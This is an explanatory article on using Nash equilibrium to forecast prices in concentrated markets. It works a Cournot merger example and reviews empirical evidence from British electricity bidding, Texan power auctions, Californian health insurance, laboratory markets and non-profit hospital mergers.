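# Nash equilibrium as a forecast of outcomes in electricity, manufacturing and health-care markets with few firms

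## What an equilibrium forecast of a market is

An equilibrium forecast of a market is a prediction of prices, quantities or other outcomes that an economist gets by modeling the market and solving the model for its Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Economists make such forecasts mainly for markets with few sellers, often because someone has to make a decision before the outcomes are known. Mergers are a standard case, because a competition authority has to allow or forbid a deal between two producers of the same good before it can observe the prices the merged firm would charge.

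Past prices alone cannot show what firms will charge after a merger or a tariff, because rivals react to one another. Pakes (2018) explains in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium* that the price that earned a firm the most before the change will probably stop being the best one as soon as a competitor changes its own price. The firm then adjusts, which may give the competitor a reason to change its price again. An economist could try to follow these reactions one by one, but much applied work looks directly for the point where they would stop, which Pakes calls a "rest point". Only at a Nash equilibrium does no profit-seeking firm have a reason to change its price.

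An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the price. For example, the owner of one of an island's two power stations has to consider how its output affects the price of electricity, while a wheat farmer can ignore the effect of one more sack on the price of wheat. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and the markup is the price minus marginal cost. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices.

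### An example market, before and after a merger

Suppose two firms, with one plant each, sell an identical good. Buyers will take everything on offer at a price of 100 minus total output, so if total output is 30 units, the price is 70. Producing q units costs a firm q²/2 in total, so its marginal cost is q. The tenth unit adds about 10 to its costs, and the fortieth adds about 40. Each firm chooses its quantity to maximize its own profit, without seeing the other's choice. This is a Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price.

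Write q1 and q2 for the two outputs. Firm 1's profit is its revenue less its cost:

(100 − q1 − q2) × q1 − q1²/2

Selling one more unit brings in the price of that unit, but it also lowers the price by 1 on each of the q1 units that the firm was selling already. The extra revenue is therefore 100 − 2q1 − q2. The extra cost is q1. Firm 1 does best to expand until the two are equal, which gives its best response:

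q1 = (100 − q2)/3

Firm 1 would produce 33.3 units if firm 2 produced nothing, and 20 if firm 2 produced 40. Firm 2's best response is the same formula with the labels swapped. Both formulas hold at once only when each firm produces 25. Total output is then 50, the price is 50, and each firm's marginal cost is 25, so the markup is 25.

Neither firm can increase its profit by changing its output alone. Each earns 50 × 25 − 25²/2 = 937.5. If one firm raises its output to 26 units while the other stays at 25, the price falls to 49 and its profit falls to 936. If it instead cuts its output to 24, the price rises to 51 and its profit is again 936.

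If one owner buys both plants, it splits production evenly, q units at each, because marginal cost rises with output at each plant. An extra unit now lowers the price on all 2q units, so it adds 100 − 4q in revenue. Setting that equal to the marginal cost q gives 20 units per plant and a price of 60.

The benchmark at the other end is the competitive outcome, in which each of the two firms takes the price as given and produces until its marginal cost equals that price. Then q = 100 − 2q, so output per plant and the price are both 33.3.

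| | Output per plant | Total output | Price | Marginal cost | Markup | Profit per plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms take the price as given | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 555.6 |
| Two firms in Nash equilibrium | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 937.5 |
| One owner of both plants | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1,000 |

The merger raises the price even though demand and the plants are unchanged. When firm 1 adds a unit, the price drops by 1, and firm 2 loses 1 on each of its 25 units. A separate firm 1 has no reason to consider that loss, but an owner of both plants bears it and therefore produces less.

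Economists follow the same procedure in real markets. The analyst specifies demand, costs, the players and what each player can choose, solves for the equilibrium, then changes one element and solves again. In the example, that element was ownership, but it could also have been a tax, a new plant or a market rule. In a real market, the analyst has to estimate demand and costs from data, which accounts for much of the work and much of the error.

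### From Cournot to Nash

In 1838, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot compared markets with one and two owners in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. For the two-owner case, he imagined the owners of identical mineral springs selling in the same market. He drew a curve for each owner showing its best output given the other's, and identified the equilibrium as the point where the curves cross. He also argued that if an owner moved away from this point, a series of ever smaller reactions would bring that owner back. The example market behaves this way. If firm 1 starts at 33.3, firm 2's best response is 22.2. Firm 1 then moves to 25.9 and firm 2 to 24.7, and each response is a third as far from the equilibrium of 25 as the one before it.

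Cournot also saw that both owners would earn more at the price a single owner would charge. He argued that they do not stay at that price because either could gain for a while by departing from it. Suppose the two firms in the example each hold output at 20, so that the price is 60 and each earns 1,000. If one firm raises its output to 26.7, its best response to 20, it earns 1,067 and the other's profit drops to 867. Cournot thought that only a formal agreement could keep them at the higher price.

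A merger can also lower prices. Cournot considered a monopolist of copper and a monopolist of zinc whose metals have no use except to make brass, and found that joint ownership lowers the price of brass. Suppose a unit of brass needs one unit of each metal, the metals cost nothing to produce, and the number of units buyers take is 100 minus the price of brass. Two separate owners each charge 33.3, so brass costs 66.7. A single owner would charge 50 for the two metals together, because cheaper zinc helps that owner sell more copper. According to Salinger (2008), *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, the European Commission relied on similar reasoning in the guidelines on non-horizontal mergers (those between firms that do not compete directly) that it accepted in November 2007. The direction of the effect therefore comes from solving the model, and an analyst who assumed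 that every merger raises prices would get the brass merger wrong.

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand reviewed Cournot's book and objected that an owner who cut the price slightly would attract all the buyers, so the undercutting would have no limit. In what textbooks now call the Bertrand model, firms choose prices and buyers choose quantities. Two sellers are enough in this model to bring the price down to marginal cost if their goods are identical and each can serve the whole market at the same constant marginal cost.

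Bertrand's name is probably attached to this model by mistake. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”*, argues from the original texts that Bertrand never proposed such a model and expected the two owners to collude. On this account, the American economist Irving Fisher was the first, in 1898, to compare the assumption that a rival's output stays fixed with the assumption that its price does, and to derive the competitive result from the assumption about price. Cournot himself described sellers as adjusting the price, and used quantities at this point because they were convenient. Dos Santos Ferreira (2025), in *Have We Done with the Cournot-Bertrand Debate?*, likewise finds that the original debate was not about quantities versus prices. The modern contrast still matters to a forecaster, because the same sellers with the same costs can end up at very different prices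 depending on whether they choose quantities or prices.

Cournot had solved particular markets, and the American mathematician John Nash later supplied the general definition. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point, for a game with any number of players, as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available against what the others do. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) makes explicit that each player acts alone, without communicating or collaborating. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided players may choose among their options at random. Some games have several equilibria, so the definition does not always give a single forecast, but the example market has only one.

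This definition applies equally well to bids in an electricity auction or the terms a hospital agrees with an insurer, because it does not depend on springs or prices. Nash's contemporaries noticed its resemblance to Cournot's work. Streb (2015), in *Nash’s interpretations of equilibrium*, quotes the economist Martin Shubik, a fellow student at Princeton, who recalled telling Nash "this is Cournot" when he first saw the idea.

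Streb also points to a passage in Nash's doctoral thesis where Nash treated an equilibrium as a rational prediction that the players could work out for themselves and would have no reason to act against. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe the same property as an announcement test. If all the players announced their strategies at once, none would want to reconsider. Suppose a newspaper printed a forecast that each firm in the example will make 25 units. A manager who believed the rival would make 25 would still choose 25. If the newspaper printed a forecast of 20 instead, a manager who believed it would choose 26.7, making the forecast wrong. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that are not equilibria, but a weaker reason to trust those that are, since real firms may not reach an equilibrium.

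### Levels, changes and ranges

A forecast can give a level, such as "the price will be 50", or a change, such as "the merger will add 10 to the price". It can also give a range. An analyst who does not know how hard the two firms compete, but is confident that they neither collude nor sell below marginal cost, might forecast that the price before any merger will lie between 33.3 and 50.

The forecasts of the price level and the price change can fail separately. If the analyst has misjudged demand and the price is really 110 minus total output, the two firms charge 55 and a single owner would charge 66. The forecast level was off by 5, but the forecast change was off by only 1, and the merger raises the price by 20% in either case. This is reassuring for an authority ruling on the merger, because it needs to know the change.

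A mistake about conduct, the way firms compete, can have the opposite effect, leaving the forecast of the price after a merger right but the forecast of the change badly wrong. A single owner of both plants charges 60 no matter how the two firms behaved when they were separate. The model gives a price of 50 before the merger, so it forecasts a rise of 10. If the firms had been taking the price as given, the old price would have been 33.3 and the rise would be 26.7. An analyst who can see the old price can detect the mistake, because 33.3 does not fit the model, but only if the analyst knows the firms' costs. A high price may come from a large markup or from expensive production, and the price alone does not show which.

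A range is less precise than a single price, but it is sometimes enough for a decision. If a regulator will step in only when two separate firms charge more than 55, a forecast of 33.3 to 50 is enough to predict that it won't. The same forecast would not be enough if the threshold were 40, because the range includes prices above and below it.

An equilibrium forecast describes where self-interested choices are expected to settle, and it is not a recommendation. In the example, the forecast price is 50, although buyers would prefer 33.3 and the firms would prefer 60. Holt and Roth note that an equilibrium can serve as advice to each player, since no one who follows it will regret doing so if the others follow it too. They also describe games in which all the players would earn more at a different outcome. This is true of the two firms in the example, but their customers would not benefit from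 the higher price the firms prefer. Judging whether 50 is a good price for society requires a measure of what buyers and firms each gain.

### What every such forecast assumes

Any equilibrium forecast assumes that the analyst has correctly identified the players. Suppose the example market has a third plant, identical to the others and separately owned, that the analyst overlooked. The price before the merger is then 40, and a merger of two of the three firms raises it to about 46.2. The increase is roughly 6, compared with 10 in the two-firm model.

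The analyst also has to know what the players want. Analysts usually assume profit, which is often reasonable, but a state-owned generator or a charitable hospital may have other goals, which would change its best response. The analyst then has to decide whether to model firms as choosing quantities or prices. Quantities may suit firms that have to commit to production well before sale, and prices may suit firms that can quickly meet whatever demand arises, but many real markets don't fit either description neatly.

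The forecast depends on timing and information, even if the rest of the model is right. If firm 1 can commit to its output before firm 2 chooses, and firm 2 sees it, firm 1 will make 28.6 units, firm 2 will make 23.8, and the price will be 47.6. The price is only slightly below the earlier 50, but the change favours firm 1 over firm 2. The solution also assumed that both firms know the demand curve and each other's costs. If a manager has to guess a rival's costs, the analyst has to model that guess.

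Finally, the forecast assumes equilibrium behaviour itself, meaning that the firms are at the rest point or will get there soon enough to matter. Pakes points out that moving between equilibria takes time, and that an economist who studies only equilibria gives up on finding out how long the move takes and what happens on the way. In the example, the price rises from 50 to 60 after the merger, and the calculation is the same whether that takes a month or five years.

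## Whether firms can be expected to play the equilibrium

The model of the example market gives a price of 50 for two separate firms, but that is a good forecast only if the two managers settle on 25 units each. Economists have given four reasons why they might. Profit-seeking firms have no reason to stay at any other output levels. Managers may be able to work out the equilibrium by reasoning, or to find it by trial and error. Firms that do neither may lose money until they close or someone buys them. Each argument has gaps, and evidence from new markets in British and Texan electricity and Californian health insurance helps to show how much those gaps matter.

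### Four arguments for equilibrium play

Pakes argues that only an equilibrium is a rest point, which means no other outcome can be permanent, provided that firms notice the profit they are missing. Near the equilibrium, that profit is small. If one of the two firms in the example makes 30 units instead of 25, its profit is 900 instead of 937.5, a loss of 4%. But the price falls by 10%, from 50 to 45, and the rival's profit falls by 13%. A forecast of 50 would therefore be well off because of a mistake that the firm would have trouble finding in its accounts.

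Managers who reason well might reach the equilibrium without adjusting first. In the example, no firm can gain by making more than 33.3 units, its best output if the other makes nothing. A manager who knows that the rival understands this will make at least 22.2 units, and further rounds of reasoning approach 25 units by the same steps as the reactions Cournot described. Each round requires another layer of knowledge about what the other manager knows.

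This kind of reasoning can fail when there are more firms. Suppose four separate firms, each with the same costs as before, share the example market. In equilibrium each makes 16.7 units and the price is 33.3. Again, no firm will make more than 33.3 units. But if a manager expects all three rivals to make that much, the best response is to make nothing, because the rivals' 100 units would push the price to zero. Any output from zero to 33.3 is therefore a best response to something the rivals might reasonably do, and further reasoning does not narrow the range.

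*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions under which players' expectations form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. With three or more, the result also requires that the players' expectations be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, and that any differences between the players' beliefs come from differences in their information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so firms might reach an equilibrium without meeting them. But rival managers rarely know this much about each other, and the result does not explain how they would find out what the others expect.

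Learning from experience requires less of managers. In a model called fictitious play, each firm expects its rivals to act as they have in the past and chooses its best response. The model needs a rule for weighing old observations against new ones, and that rule can determine whether the firms ever settle. Suppose the four firms each made 20 units last month, so that the price was 20. If every manager expects last month to repeat itself, each firm's best response to 60 units from its rivals is 13.3 units, and the price rises to 46.7. The next month, each manager expects only 40 units from the rivals and goes back to making 20. The price then swings between 20 and 46.7 forever. If the managers instead average over all past months, after those two months each expects 16.7 units from every rival and responds with 16.7, and the market stays at the equilibrium.

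Firms may also have to learn about buyers. In adaptive learning, a model that macroeconomists developed, each firm estimates demand from the data it has, acts on the estimate, and revises it when new data arrive. This works only if the data vary enough for firms to detect a mistake. Suppose both firms in the two-firm example wrongly believe that an extra unit lowers the price by 0.5 instead of 1. Each then expands to 28.6 units, and the price is 42.9. If they repeat that output every month, they see the same price every month and cannot discover that they have misjudged demand.

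Finally, competition for survival might lead to an equilibrium even if no manager thinks or learns. Firms that choose badly earn less, and in time they may close or sell out to firms that choose better. But a firm can survive without making its best response, as long as it covers its costs and keeps up with its rivals. Suppose one firm in the two-firm example always makes 30 units, and the other makes its best response, 23.3 units. The first earns 950 and the second earns 817, so if the less profitable firm leaves, the market loses the firm that was making its best response.

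### Britain's market for frequency response

The frequency of an electricity supply drifts whenever production and consumption differ. National Grid, the company that ran Britain's transmission system, had to keep it within 1% of 50 hertz, so it needed generators whose output it could raise or lower within seconds. This service is called frequency response. Until November 2005, generators had to provide it at a fixed price of about £1.7 per megawatt-hour. From then on, the owner of each generating unit named a price once a month, and National Grid's software chose among the units. The price doubled within a year. National Grid had opposed the new system because regulations fixed how much of the service it had to buy, and it expected the sellers to take advantage of that.

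Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017) followed the bids for six years in *Just starting out*. Demand and the set of sellers were fairly stable until the middle of 2009, so they could attribute the earlier changes in bids to learning. At first the owners disagreed widely about what to charge. Some priced themselves out of the market, and others left their bids alone for months. A manager at Drax, the company that earned the most from frequency response, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from the service more than tripled within a year.

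The average price rose from £3.1 in November 2005 to £7.2 in February 2007. Then two smaller sellers, Seabank and Barking, cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax, which then lowered its own. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its bid for two months, saw that nobody copied it, and lowered it again. By May 2009 the average price was down to £4.8, and for the remaining 29 months it stayed between £4.3 and £5.1. Bids had also moved much closer together. Doraszelski and colleagues conclude that, after about three and a half years of monthly bidding, the market had reached a rest point consistent with a Nash equilibrium.

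To compare equilibrium with learning, they first estimated how National Grid's purchases responded to bids. They then inferred each unit's cost from the bids of the last 29 months, assuming only that firms made no systematic mistakes by then. These estimates let them compute the equilibrium bids in any month, as well as the bids a firm would make if it was still learning. They modeled a learning firm's beliefs about rivals with fictitious play and its beliefs about National Grid with adaptive learning. They left out the first 16 months because these learning models cannot account for deliberate experiments or for such large differences between firms.

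The table gives the average error in the predicted price, in pounds per megawatt-hour. In the learning models shown, each firm responds to its rivals' bids from the previous month.

| Model | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, firms know demand | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Learning about rivals, firms know demand | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Learning about rivals and about National Grid's sensitivity to price | 0.28 | 0.15 |

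While bids were still falling, the learning models did clearly better than the equilibrium. The equilibrium price depends only on demand and costs, which had barely changed, so it went almost immediately to the level that the actual price took two more years to reach. Once bids had settled, the learning models and the equilibrium did almost equally well.

A regulator would usually need a forecast for more than one month ahead, so Doraszelski and colleagues also ran the learning models over many months, feeding each month's predicted bids, instead of the real ones, into the next prediction. While prices were falling, the model in which firms learned about both rivals and price sensitivity still missed by only 0.31 on average. In the later period its error was 0.27, worse than the equilibrium's 0.17.

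The good fit of the equilibrium in the later period is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cost estimates are the ones that best explain the bids from that same period, so they should predict those bids fairly well. The fit is more convincing given that the estimated costs average £1.40, which is plausible next to the old regulated price of £1.7, and that bids stayed close to their equilibrium levels even though conditions changed more after mid-2009 than before. In July 2010, for example, National Grid nearly doubled the amount of frequency response it bought through separate long-term contracts. However, none of the predictions was a true forecast, since the demand estimates draw on all six years of data.

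It probably took so long because mistakes lost firms little profit. Doraszelski and colleagues calculated what each of the ten largest firms would have earned if it had known its rivals' bids and the state of demand in advance. Most firms' bids were around 15% to 20% away from the best bid, but Pakes puts the average loss of profit at 3.5%, with a range of 0.5% to 8.2%. The 3.5% overstates what a firm could have gained, because no firm could have known its rivals' bids in advance. The energy company RWE rarely updated its bids and lost about £768,000 over six years, which might not have paid for an employee to watch the market full-time. As in the example where one firm makes 30 units, errors that barely reduce firms' profits can change the price a lot.

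The slow adjustment mostly moved money between National Grid and the generators. The amount of frequency response National Grid bought did not depend on the price, and the units had similar costs, so the cost of supply depended little on which units provided it. The average cost was £1.318, compared with £1.313 if the firms had been in equilibrium. A forecaster who assumed equilibrium could therefore have been badly wrong about the price but nearly right about the cost of production.

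### Power auctions in Texas

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market in August 2001. Generating companies sold most of their power in advance, and an hourly auction, which handled about 2% to 5% of the power traded, covered the gap between planned output and actual demand. Each company submitted a schedule of how much it would raise or lower its output from the planned level at each price. An equilibrium in such schedules is called a supply function equilibrium. It is difficult to solve for, but checking whether a particular company is making its best response is much easier.

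Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, made this check for 99 Texan auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, when the companies already had a year of practice. The researchers knew the rivals' bids, so they could work out how much demand was left for a company at each price. They also knew the fuel costs and the efficiency of the power plants, so they could calculate marginal cost directly. This allowed them to detect bad bidding, whereas the British study had to infer costs from the bids, which requires an assumption about how well firms bid.

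Reliant, one of the two largest companies, bid close to its best response. Each of the others captured less than half of the extra profit that optimal bidding would have earned over using the auction only to meet existing contracts. Small companies typically offered too little power at too high a price. One offered 35 megawatts when it had nearly 400 available from plants already running.

The companies could have done better using public information, because the grid operator published their combined bids after two days. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that every company except the largest would have earned more by submitting the best response to its rivals' bids from three days earlier. They also considered whether the small companies might have been colluding, but the large companies would have had to pay many small ones to stay out, since a company that sells nothing in the auction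 earns nothing there.

They used a cognitive hierarchy model to describe such bidding. Players in this model differ in how many steps of strategic thinking they take. A level-0 player does not think about rivals. A level-1 player believes that all rivals are level 0, a level-2 player believes that they are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 responds optimally to their beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong because each player assumes that all the others take fewer steps.

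In the two-firm example, a level-0 manager might ignore the rival and make 33.3 units. A level-1 manager would then make 22.2. A level-2 manager who thinks that levels 0 and 1 are equally likely expects 27.8 units from the rival and makes 24.1, close to the equilibrium of 25. The price depends on both managers' levels, and is 33.3 if both are level-0 and 55.6 if both are level-1.

For Texas, Hortaçsu and colleagues assumed that a level-0 company offers exactly the power it already owes under its contracts, whatever the price. They computed the bids each of twelve companies would make at every level and estimated how a company's likely level depends on its size. The smallest company had about a 50% chance of being level 0 and a 35% chance of being level 1, while the largest companies ranked much higher. Companies whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance also tended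 to rank higher. According to interviews, the larger companies had trading floors and custom software, while the people who handled bidding at the smaller ones often specialized in running the plant.

An outage at a nuclear plant in October and November 2002 then provided a test by taking about 2,300 megawatts off the grid. More expensive plants had to fill the gap, and the remaining suppliers could not expand as easily when the price rose. A company that held back some power could therefore push the price up further than before. A strategic bidder should have responded by offering less additional power for each dollar the price rose. The three largest companies did so, offering about 73 extra megawatts per dollar before the outage and about 26 during it. The three smallest offered about 1.3 in both periods. Small companies did adjust their bids when their own costs changed, so they paid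 some attention to the auction, but apparently not to their rivals.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimated the cognitive hierarchy model without the outage period and used it to predict profits during the outage. Its predictions accounted for 56% of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25% for a model in which every company makes its best response to the others' actual bids. This is a success for the model, though some of the fit comes from choosing a level-0 rule that resembles what the weakest bidders were doing. A forecaster in a different market would have to find a new rule, perhaps without any bid data.

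The small companies' bidding was unprofitable, and it also raised the cost of generating power. They asked too much for power from cheap plants, so the grid operator had to call on more expensive plants elsewhere. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that the market would be 9% to 16% more efficient if the least strategic companies bid as strategically as the median company. They measure inefficiency by comparing generating costs with the costs if all twelve companies bid their marginal costs. The estimate applies to the balancing auction, a small part of the Texan power trade.

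A merger can have the same effect as better training. If a large company buys a small one and takes over its bidding, the small company's cheap plants run more often. In the simulations, this gain outweighed the harm from greater market power when the target was small and unsophisticated, but not when it was medium-sized. An ordinary equilibrium forecast would miss the gain because it assumes that the small company was already bidding well before the merger.

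Companies did not learn to bid much better during the sample period. They offered about the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first, and the estimated improvement was too small to matter. The weak bidders may have improved later, since the data on bids end in January 2003. Competition had not driven them out either. By 2005, four years after the market opened, only one company in the study had changed hands, and nearly all the weak bidders were still in business under the same owners.

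### Health insurance in California

A health insurer needs to know who will buy a plan, not just how many people will, because sicker customers cost more. Insurers had little information about this when the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-care law, created subsidized exchanges that opened in 2014. Many potential customers had never had insurance. The law also barred insurers from charging people more for being ill and limited how much more they could charge older people.

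Insurers in California had to file cost forecasts with the state regulator, which can be compared with their actual costs. In 2014, Kaiser overestimated its average monthly cost per customer by $115 and Blue Shield by $96, while Health Net underestimated by $118. By 2018, Blue Shield and Anthem, the other large insurer, were within $5 of the actual figure. In *Firm Learning in a Selection Market*, Lucarelli and Saltzman (2024) used these filings and nearly 10 million records of the plans people chose to study how the insurers' ignorance of their costs affected premiums.

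They built an adaptive learning model of the exchange. For each year from 2016 to 2018, they estimated demand, customers' health risks and the cost of claims using only information from earlier years, as an insurer would have had to. They then solved for the equilibrium premiums again using estimates from all the years of data, to represent full information. With full information, average premiums before subsidies would have been 6.9% higher in 2016 ($424 a month instead of $396), 3.4% higher in 2017 and only 0.1% higher in 2018.

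Insurers had charged too little to maximize their profit. They overestimated how sensitive customers were to price, and underestimated both how reluctant people are to switch plans and how large their customers' claims would be, especially for those under 45. Overestimating price sensitivity has the same effect as in the example market, where two firms that underestimate their effect on the price produce too much and end up with a price of 42.9. With full information, insurers would have earned $347 more per person in 2016. Most of that would have come from taxpayers, because the subsidies rise with premiums, and government spending would have been $274 higher per person.

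Lucarelli and Saltzman checked their model against the cost forecasts in the insurers' filings, which they had not used to estimate it. The learning model's average error was 19% smaller than the full-information model's. But the learning model has three times as many parameters, which makes a good fit easier. The full-information model scored better on the strictest of the statistical measures that correct for this, though the learning model scored better on two milder ones. The improvement was largest for the most generous plans, whose customers are the hardest to predict, and it shrank over time. These figures are from the 2024 draft, and the version in the *Journal of Risk & Insurance* (Lucarelli and Saltzman, 2026) has the same main conclusions.

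In this model, insurers play an equilibrium. Each sets the premiums that maximize its expected profit given its rivals' premiums, and their only errors are in their beliefs about customers and costs. Lucarelli and Saltzman justify assuming equilibrium by pointing out that insurers could read each other's filings during a review lasting several months. Their results therefore concern the assumption that firms know demand and costs, and provide little evidence on whether insurers could predict one another. A forecaster who models the firms' strategic behavior exactly right can still be off by 7% if the firms are misinformed.

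The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, forecast premiums on the exchanges before the exchanges existed. It later concluded that it had substantially overestimated both premiums and spending on subsidies. According to Lucarelli and Saltzman, the forecast would have been more accurate if it had allowed for the insurers' uncertainty. Uninformed insurers did charge less, which is consistent with the overestimate. But Lucarelli and Saltzman did not rerun the office's forecast, which covered the whole country and may have been wrong for other reasons.

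It would also have been hard to make the correction in advance. Someone forecasting before 2014 would have had to guess that insurers would err on the low side rather than the high side. They could not have used the learning model to predict this, because it needs data from the market it describes. Lucarelli and Saltzman could not produce reliable estimates even for 2015, because one year of choices is not enough to measure how reluctant people are to switch.

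### Cournot markets in the laboratory

In laboratory markets, experimenters set demand and costs, so they know exactly what the equilibrium is. Participants act as firms, choose quantities over many rounds, and earn money according to their profits. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran such markets with two, three, four and five firms under otherwise similar conditions, and reviewed the earlier experiments.

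The number of firms made a large difference. With two firms, Huck and colleagues found that participants sometimes colluded by holding back output to keep the price up. With three, output tended to be at the Nash level. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and typically settled at or above the Nash level, in some cases close to what firms would produce if they took the price as given.

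If firms in the example market behaved like this, the equilibrium price forecast would be too low for two firms, about right for three, and right or too high for four. With two firms, the equilibrium price is 50, and full collusion would raise it to 60. With three, the equilibrium price is 40. With four, it is 33.3, and price-taking firms with the same plants would bring it down to 20. A merger from four firms to three could raise the price by more than the model predicts, because the four may have been competing harder than in equilibrium.

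More practice can move people away from the one-round equilibrium. In an earlier experiment, behaviour was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds, then slowly became collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and found the same shift in markets with two firms, which fits the idea that repetition can sustain collusion. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the equilibrium level.

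In other experiments, collusion was mostly greater when there were fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites work by Fonseca and colleagues in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two, when participants could not communicate. Waichman and colleagues also found more frequent collusion with two firms than with three when communication was not possible, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part.

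Imitation may help explain the high output in the larger groups. In the two-firm example, a firm that makes 30 units while its rival makes 25 earns 900, and the rival earns 812.5. A participant who copies whoever earned the most will expand output, even though the firm making 30 would have earned more by making less. Firms outside the laboratory can also see who is doing well, but they usually have more money at stake and more time to work out why.

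### Signs a forecaster can check

The age of the market is the easiest sign to check. British generators took about three and a half years to settle, and Californian insurers' ignorance had almost stopped affecting premiums by the exchange's fifth year. A forecast for a market in its first two or three years should give a wide range both above and below the equilibrium price, because inexperienced insurers in California charged too little, while British bids overshot the level at which they later settled.

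A market's age is a better guide than the number of rounds played to how close firms are to equilibrium. Californian insurers set their premiums once a year and had largely corrected their mistakes after four or five attempts. Texas held 8,760 hourly auctions in its first year, and most bidders remained far from their best responses. Bidding was harder in Texas than in Britain, because Texan firms had to write a whole schedule for every hour, while a British generator chose one price a month. But the insurers' problem was also difficult. They had to file detailed cost forecasts for review, which may have forced someone at each company to compare the previous forecast with the results.

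High stakes should make firms try harder, but the evidence is mixed. In Texas, a rough calculation by Hortaçsu and colleagues suggests that optimal bidding would have earned each company between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than supplying only its contracted quantity. That would have paid for a trading team, yet several companies still did not bid well. In Britain, larger firms were not noticeably better than smaller ones at moving their bids in the right direction. It is probably more useful to know whether someone at the firm has the job of setting the price, and the training and time to do it. Where only the large firms have such a person, a forecaster can model them as making best responses and assume that the small firms will go on bidding as before.

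Firms need feedback that arrives quickly and shows them what they need to know. National Grid published every unit's bids and sales, so a generator preparing its next bid knew its rivals' current prices and how much each had sold the month before. Insurers, by contrast, had complete claims data only for 2014 when they proposed premiums for 2016. Firms also learn more when prices have varied. British bids were so erratic in the first 16 months that a firm analysing them could have estimated National Grid's sensitivity to price to within 2% of the final figure by the time prices began to fall. Where prices have hardly moved, firms may be wrong about their customers for years, and so may a forecaster who relies on the same data.

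Finally, a forecaster should ask how much of what firms have learned will still apply after the change. A merger in an old market leaves the buyers and most rivals unchanged, but a new auction format or kind of subsidy can make past experience useless. Pakes concludes that learning models do better after changes large enough to make firms reconsider both demand and their rivals' likely behaviour, and that experienced firms respond to smaller changes much as the equilibrium predicts, with a short lag. After a large change, the equilibrium price is better treated as a forecast for several years ahead. A learning model can help with the years in between, but the British one needed 16 months of bids before it could start.

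## Choosing the players and their aims, including governments

In the example market, two firms maximize their profits, the buyers take the price as given, and there is no government. An analyst who models a real market has to settle each of these points before solving the model. A mistake about any of them can change the forecast as much as a mistake about demand.

### Strategic players and price-takers

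A strategic player considers its own effect on the price, while a price-taker ignores it. In the Cournot model, this difference matters more for larger firms. If each extra unit lowers the price by 1, a firm that sells 25 units stops expanding when its marginal cost is still 25 below the price. A firm that sells 2 units stops when the gap is 2, which is almost what a price-taker would do.

Suppose a third plant joins the two in the example. If it has the same costs as the others and its owner is strategic, the price is 40. If its owner takes the price as given and the other two firms anticipate that, the third plant makes 30 units, the others make 20 each, and the price is 30. If the third plant is instead small, with a marginal cost of 20 times its output, the price is 48.8 when its owner is strategic and 48.2 when its owner takes the price as given. Treating small firms as price-takers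 usually changes the forecast little and makes the model easier to solve.

The small companies in the Texan power auctions seemed to ignore their rivals, but they didn't act as price-takers either. A price-taker offers every unit that costs less to produce than the market price, and these companies offered far less. A model that treated them as price-takers would have forecast too much cheap power.

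Buyers are usually price-takers because each is small, but a national health service that bargains over the price of medicines is a player. The analyst should also model another part of government as a player if its choices depend on what firms do or on what it expects them to do. Otherwise the analyst can include the existing rules in the model as fixed.

### Non-profit hospitals

In the 1990s, US antitrust authorities went to court to stop eight hospital mergers and lost every time. *The Accuracy of Hospital Merger Screening Methods* (Garmon, 2015) reports that the courts in two of those cases accepted that the hospitals would not use any additional market power because they were non-profits.

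Whether that is plausible depends on what a non-profit does with its money. Vita and Sacher (2001) describe two possibilities in *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers*. A hospital that the local community sponsors and runs might behave like a consumer cooperative and avoid overcharging its members. But a hospital that spends its profits on something its managers value, such as care for the poor, might set the same prices as a for-profit hospital, since a larger profit pays for more care.

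Even the cooperative kind of non-profit can raise its prices after a merger. Suppose each firm in the example maximizes its own profit plus half of buyers' gain, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. When one firm lowers the price by 1, it loses 1 on each of its own units, but buyers gain 1 on every unit in the market, which is twice as many. Half of that gain exactly offsets the firm's loss, so each firm expands until its marginal cost equals the price, which is 33.3. A single owner with the same aims loses 1 on the units from both plants, and half of the buyers' gain offsets only half of that loss, so the owner charges 50. The merger therefore raises the price by 16.7, compared with 10 when the firms care only about profit. Real hospitals negotiate prices with insurers, so these numbers don't apply to them, but evidence that non-profits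 charge less does not show that their mergers are harmless.

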